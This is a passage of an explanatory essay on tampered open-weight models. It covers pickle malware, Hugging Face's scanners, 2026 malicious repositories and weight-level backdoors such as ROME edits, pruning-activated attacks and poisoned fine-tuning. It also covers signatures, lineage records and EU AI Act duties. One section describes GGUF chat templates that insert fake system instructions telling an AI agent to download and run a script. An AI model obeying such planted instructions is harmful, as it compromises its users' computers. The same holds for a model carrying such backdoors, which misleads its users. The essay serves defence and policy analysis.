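A model file can contain programs as well as numbers. The best-known risk comes from pickle, a file format that PyTorch has long used for model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding data, and the computer follows them when it opens the file. An attacker can add instructions that run any program they like as soon as the victim loads the model, before it generates any text.

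According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, scans every file each time somebody uploads a change. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a second check, which lists the outside functions that a pickle file would call, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof". According to the same page, ClamAV doesn't recognise pickle attacks, but Cisco, which maintains it, has since added this ability. A third scan, described in Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024), looks for passwords and access keys uploaded by mistake.

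Hugging Face also shows results from outside companies, including JFrog, whose scanner looks for malicious code inside model files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that the code in these files is often harmless, so the scanner has to work out what the code does. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that the scanner flags models in nine file types if they run code while loading. JFrog and Hugging Face sometimes disagree about which models are dangerous. Another company, Protect AI, provides a scanner called Guardian, which Hugging Face says catches attacks that use pickle or Keras (another model format), as well as "other exploits". Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* says that the company has scanned 4 million models.

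Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that collects the findings of many antivirus programs. According to its announcement, Hugging Face looks up each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, in VirusTotal's database. Changing a single weight gives the file a completely different hash, so a newly edited model won't match anything in the database, even if the original model is there.

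These scanners have very little to detect in an attack on the weights. A ROME edit changes some numbers in a matrix, but it adds no code and leaves the file valid. Safetensors, a newer format that stores weights without instructions, stops a model from running code when it loads, but an attacker can save an edited matrix in it as easily as an original one.

The companies involved know about this second kind of danger. JFrog distinguishes code that runs when a model loads from backdoors that act when the model answers. VirusTotal (2025) lists hidden backdoors among the risks of downloading models. Guardian's "other exploits" might include backdoors that add unusual parts to a network. But the security pages listed in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* cover malware, pickle files, leaked secrets and the two outside scanners. None of the scans that Hugging Face describes involves prompting a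 model or comparing its weights with those of its base model. A clean result therefore means that the scanners found no malicious code, but it gives almost no information about how the model will answer.

### Malicious repositories in 2026

Attackers use Hugging Face, but the known incidents from 2026 involve code or instructions stored alongside the weights. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal information in text. OpenAI released the real model in late April, according to The Hacker News (2026), and HiddenLayer identified the fake on 7 May.

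The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script. The script appeared to load a model while it fetched commands from a website. On Windows computers, these commands installed a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The theft didn't involve the model's answers, so it worked even if the victim never asked the model anything.

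A script in the repository downloaded the program that stole the data from the internet. A scanner that read every file would have found the script but not the program, and the attacker could change what the script downloaded without uploading anything new to the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same script.

The fake model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatically created accounts. An attacker could promote an edited or backdoored model in the same way.

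The second incident came to light in November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of victims may be lower than the figure in the title, because one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

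All five models were GGUF files, a common format for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation before it reaches the model. When a trigger phrase appeared, one attacker's template inserted a fake system instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script. The other attacker hid a program at the end of the model file, in a part that the software loading the model doesn't read. This attacker later changed the template so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program.

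To a user, a template with a trigger behaves much like a backdoor in the weights. But anyone who opens the template can read the trigger and the instruction that follows it, whereas a backdoor in the weights is a change to thousands or millions of numbers that mean nothing individually.

Düzgün provides a tool that removes harmful templates and hidden programs by rebuilding the file without changing its weights. This is the right repair for these five models, but it wouldn't remove a false fact or a backdoor in the weights. The scan's rate of about 1.5 malicious models per million repositories covers only one kind of attack, so it can't be used to estimate how many models have tampered weights.

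Weights can also hide malware. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, research from 2021 that stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. The malware does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, so the weights only deliver the code, and the attack doesn't depend on the model's output.

### Attacks on weights outside the laboratory

None of these repositories needed tampered weights to do harm. One of the six that HiddenLayer linked to the fake Privacy Filter had "Merged" in its name, but the harmful code was in the script, and HiddenLayer's report doesn't suggest that merging played a part. PoisonGPT did put an edited model on Hugging Face, but as a demonstration, which its makers announced. Many people also upload models with their refusals removed, but they usually say so. Both models with a program hidden at the end of the file were advertised as uncensored, which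 suggests that attackers see people looking for such models as good targets.

No covert attack through editing, merging or pruning has been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Malware that steals passwords leaves evidence, because money goes missing and the program contacts a server that investigators can trace. A false answer about a medicine leaves no such evidence, and Youssef and colleagues point out that users who notice one will probably treat it as an ordinary AI mistake. If each attack of this kind had a 5% chance of being recognised and reported, the chance that ten attacks would all go unreported would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

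On the other hand, such attacks may really be rare. A thief gains more from a program that empties cryptocurrency wallets than from a model that gets one fact wrong. An attacker who wants to influence what a model says also has simpler options than editing. Digital Trends describes an experiment from July 2026 in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code with a serious security flaw. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, so a lack of money or computing power probably isn't what has held attackers back.

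### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are one response to fake models. The publisher computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly these files, so it fails if anyone has changed even one weight since.

Hugging Face stores models with Git, a system that records every change to a set of files. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who can upload a change but doesn't check the name they enter as its author, so an uploader can claim that somebody else wrote it. If the change carries a signature that matches a key in the author's Hugging Face account, the site marks it as "Verified".

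The badge is less useful when the user doesn't already know the publisher. Account holders add their own keys, so someone with a misleading account name can publish verified changes. Mithril Security could have validly signed PoisonGPT with a key belonging to its EleuterAI account. Only checking for the real EleutherAI's key would have protected a user. Similarly, a signature from OpenAI would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter only to people who looked for one.

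The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a project for signing whole models. Its tool lists the hashes of all the files in a model and signs the list. A user can then check that nobody has replaced, added or removed a file, even if they got the model from a different website. This would reveal a script or chat template that somebody added after the model was signed, but not one that the publisher included before signing.

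According to the page on pickle files, a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe. Suppose a publisher signs a model that contains a pruning-activated attack. The user confirms the signature, tests the model and prunes it. Pruning changes the weights, so the signature no longer applies to the file the user runs. The user can prove who published the original, which may help hold the publisher responsible, but the pruned model is still harmful.

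Merging causes the same problem. A user may have a valid signature for each of three models, but the merged model has no signature until somebody signs it. If the person who merged them signs it, the signature proves only that this person published the merged model.

Converting a file also breaks its signature, even when the numbers in it stay the same, because the new format arranges the bytes differently. The user then has to trust the converter as well, and attackers can target automatic converters. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an older weakness in a Hugging Face security feature, a service that converted models to Safetensors. An attacker could have impersonated the service to upload their own changes.

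### Records and test results for modified models

A lineage record, a signed form of the full record of changes described earlier, would link the signature on an original model to the version a user downloads. Whoever performed an operation would sign an entry listing the hashes of the input files, the operation and its settings, and the hash of the output file. The entry for a pruned model might name the original checkpoint, the pruning method (Wanda at 50% sparsity) and the calibration data.

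Such a record is only a claim until somebody checks it, and claims about fine-tuning are the hardest to check. Youssef and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this. A publisher offers a model that summarises news articles well, and says they fine-tuned it on a large collection of news. That may be true, but the publisher has also edited the model to favour a political view. A record that mentions only the fine-tuning would be accurate but would leave out the edit.

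Youssef and colleagues want someone to verify that a published model resulted solely from the training its publisher describes. Doing this for every model would be expensive. A hub could start with the most popular models, though the fake Privacy Filter shows that download counts are a poor measure of popularity.

They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare how they edited a model and which facts they changed. A hub could list models with the badge more prominently. Attackers would lie or declare nothing, so the badge would help mainly if it became common enough for users to be wary of models without one.

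Youssef and colleagues also propose a model that anyone can use but only people with a secret key can edit. Editing it without the key would ruin its general abilities. They accept that such a model would be hard to build. One reason to release weights is to let users correct a model's mistakes themselves, and this design would prevent that. An attacker could also use merging or pruning instead, unless the protection covered them too.

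Publishing test results for modified versions is more practical. A developer who expects people to prune a model could prune it in the usual ways, run the same safety tests on each version, and publish the results with each file's hash. Publishing the pruned files too would be better still, because users could then download exactly what the developer tested. If users prune the model themselves, small differences in software or hardware may change a few weights and therefore the hash, even though the two models might behave almost identically.

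The person who merges a model is in the best position to publish its test results. But an attacker can invent test results as easily as a description, so they are more trustworthy if someone independent has run the tests and signed the results.

### The argument that editing is a serious risk

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Youssef and colleagues argued that editing methods suit attackers because they are easy to get, need little compute, work well and are hard to notice. They also argued that researchers have already used these methods for harmful purposes, that hubs let people publish modified models and don't verify the changes, and that neither the public nor institutions pay enough attention to the danger.

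The paper's evidence that editing is cheap is fairly strong. Free software packages offer several editing methods with worked examples. Once someone has trained the network that MEND uses, MEND can change ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model in less than 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. But Paxton-Fear's experiment shows that fine-tuning can also be cheap. The argument about verification applies to both methods, and Youssef and colleagues say that hubs should verify fine-tuned models and adapters too.

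Ordinary users would probably find an edit hard to notice, because they are unlikely to run the kind of test that reveals it.

The paper also rates how vulnerable different groups are. It rates companies that develop or fine-tune models as not very vulnerable, since they have the skill to choose trustworthy models. People who download a model and run it themselves are more vulnerable. The most vulnerable are people who only see a model's output, for example in an article that a journalist wrote with its help, because they may not know that a model was involved. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements. They may understate the risk from fine-tuners, who often start from other people's derived models and can unknowingly pass on a hidden fault.

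Youssef and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker.** They reply that researchers have already fixed several of the worst problems, including cases in which a single ROME edit made a model collapse. The results for small numbers of edits support them. After thousands of edits, damage is still a real limit.
- **Most people use closed models such as ChatGPT, so few would meet an edited one.** They reply that journalists and organisations concerned about privacy often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee with access could edit a closed model. The first reply accepts that the number of direct users is smaller. The second depends on how well each company protects its weights.
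- **Models already make mistakes and show bias, so editing adds nothing new.** They reply that an edit can be more targeted. Many tests for bias and misinformation look for a pattern across many answers, and one planted falsehood doesn't create such a pattern.

The last reply is the most convincing, because an attacker can target one company, medicine or candidate and leave everything else alone, while an ordinary model's mistakes are not chosen to benefit anyone. The paper shows what attackers could do, but it has no data on actual attacks, so it can't establish whether they happen often enough to be a serious risk.

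### Open models and closed models

These attacks could be an argument against releasing weights. Anyone who can download a model can tamper with it and upload the result. A hub can delete the page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. After Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter, HiddenLayer still had to tell people who had run it to wipe their computers. A company that offers a model only through its own service can replace a faulty version for all its users at once. Outsiders also can't edit, merge or prune the company's copy unless they steal the weights or get help from an employee.

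Open weights also make many of the defences possible. Subtracting a base model's weights, reading an edit from a matrix and restoring refusals by merging all require access to the weights. With that access, other people can repair a model if its publisher won't. Independent researchers also discovered most of the attacks in this field by experimenting on open models.

Users of a closed model have to trust it without seeing it, as Digital Trends notes in its account of Paxton-Fear's experiment. The company could secretly edit, merge, prune or quantize the model, and outsiders could only compare its answers before and after. They could notice that refusals had become weaker but would struggle to find out why. A backdoor with an unknown trigger would be even harder to find than in an open model, since they could not examine the weights.

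Open weights can be inspected, but most people who download a model don't compare its weights with anything. They benefit if a hub, a researcher or a company does so and publishes what it finds. Responsibility for an open model may also be split among a developer, two modifiers and a converter who have never been in contact, whereas one company is responsible for a closed model.

Withholding future models would do little about attacks on models that are already public. A false fact or a backdoor can also do harm in a small model if people rely on it. The attacks are a strong reason for hubs to verify modified models, and a weaker reason for developers to stop releasing weights. The case for withholding weights is stronger if the main concern is that people will deliberately remove a very capable model's refusals, because verifying uploads would not help with that.

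### Who has legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is the person or company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. With some exceptions, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model with about one billion parameters typically takes this much computation to train, so most of the models in these studies are large enough to be near or above the threshold.

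Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate how much the original used, they can use a fixed threshold instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives this as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk (the most capable ones).

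Editing, merging and pruning all require far fewer operations than even the lower threshold of about 3.3 × 10²². The estimates below are for a model with 7.61 billion parameters and a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Modification | Approximate operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An edit that takes 16 seconds | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 million |
| Pruning with Wanda, using 250,000 tokens of calibration data | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 9 million |
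| Adding three task vectors to a base model | less than 10¹¹ | more than 300 billion |

The same chip would have to run for more than a year to reach the threshold, so an attacker who removed a model's refusals in 16 seconds would not normally become its provider.

Merging is slightly less clear than the table suggests. The overview lists "weight merging" among the things that count towards a model's training compute. This could mean only the calculations in the merge itself, which are negligible, or it could also include the training of the models that were merged, in which case somebody who averaged two models on a laptop could exceed the limit. The narrower reading fits better with the Commission's aim of making modifiers into providers only in exceptional cases.

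The threshold is also only an indication. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a very capable model's refusals might significantly change its systemic risk, even if it took little computing power. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a case against someone who made a small edit seems unlikely.

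A modifier who became a provider would not necessarily have to look for hidden behaviour either. For most models, their duties would cover only the modification. They would have to document what they changed, summarise any new training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. Only a provider of a model with systemic risk has to test it for such risks, report serious incidents and protect it against tampering and theft.

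The original developer remains the provider of the original model. Hosting a model doesn't make a hub its provider, so these rules don't require Hugging Face to verify what people upload. A company that builds the modified model into a product has separate duties as the provider of an AI system. Youssef and colleagues point to Article 15 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against deliberate alteration of the model. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider may be several steps down the supply chain from the person who tampered with the weights.

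The guidelines cover only the AI Act. Other laws, such as those against fraud and computer misuse, may apply to anyone who deliberately publishes a harmful model, if investigators can identify who ran the account.
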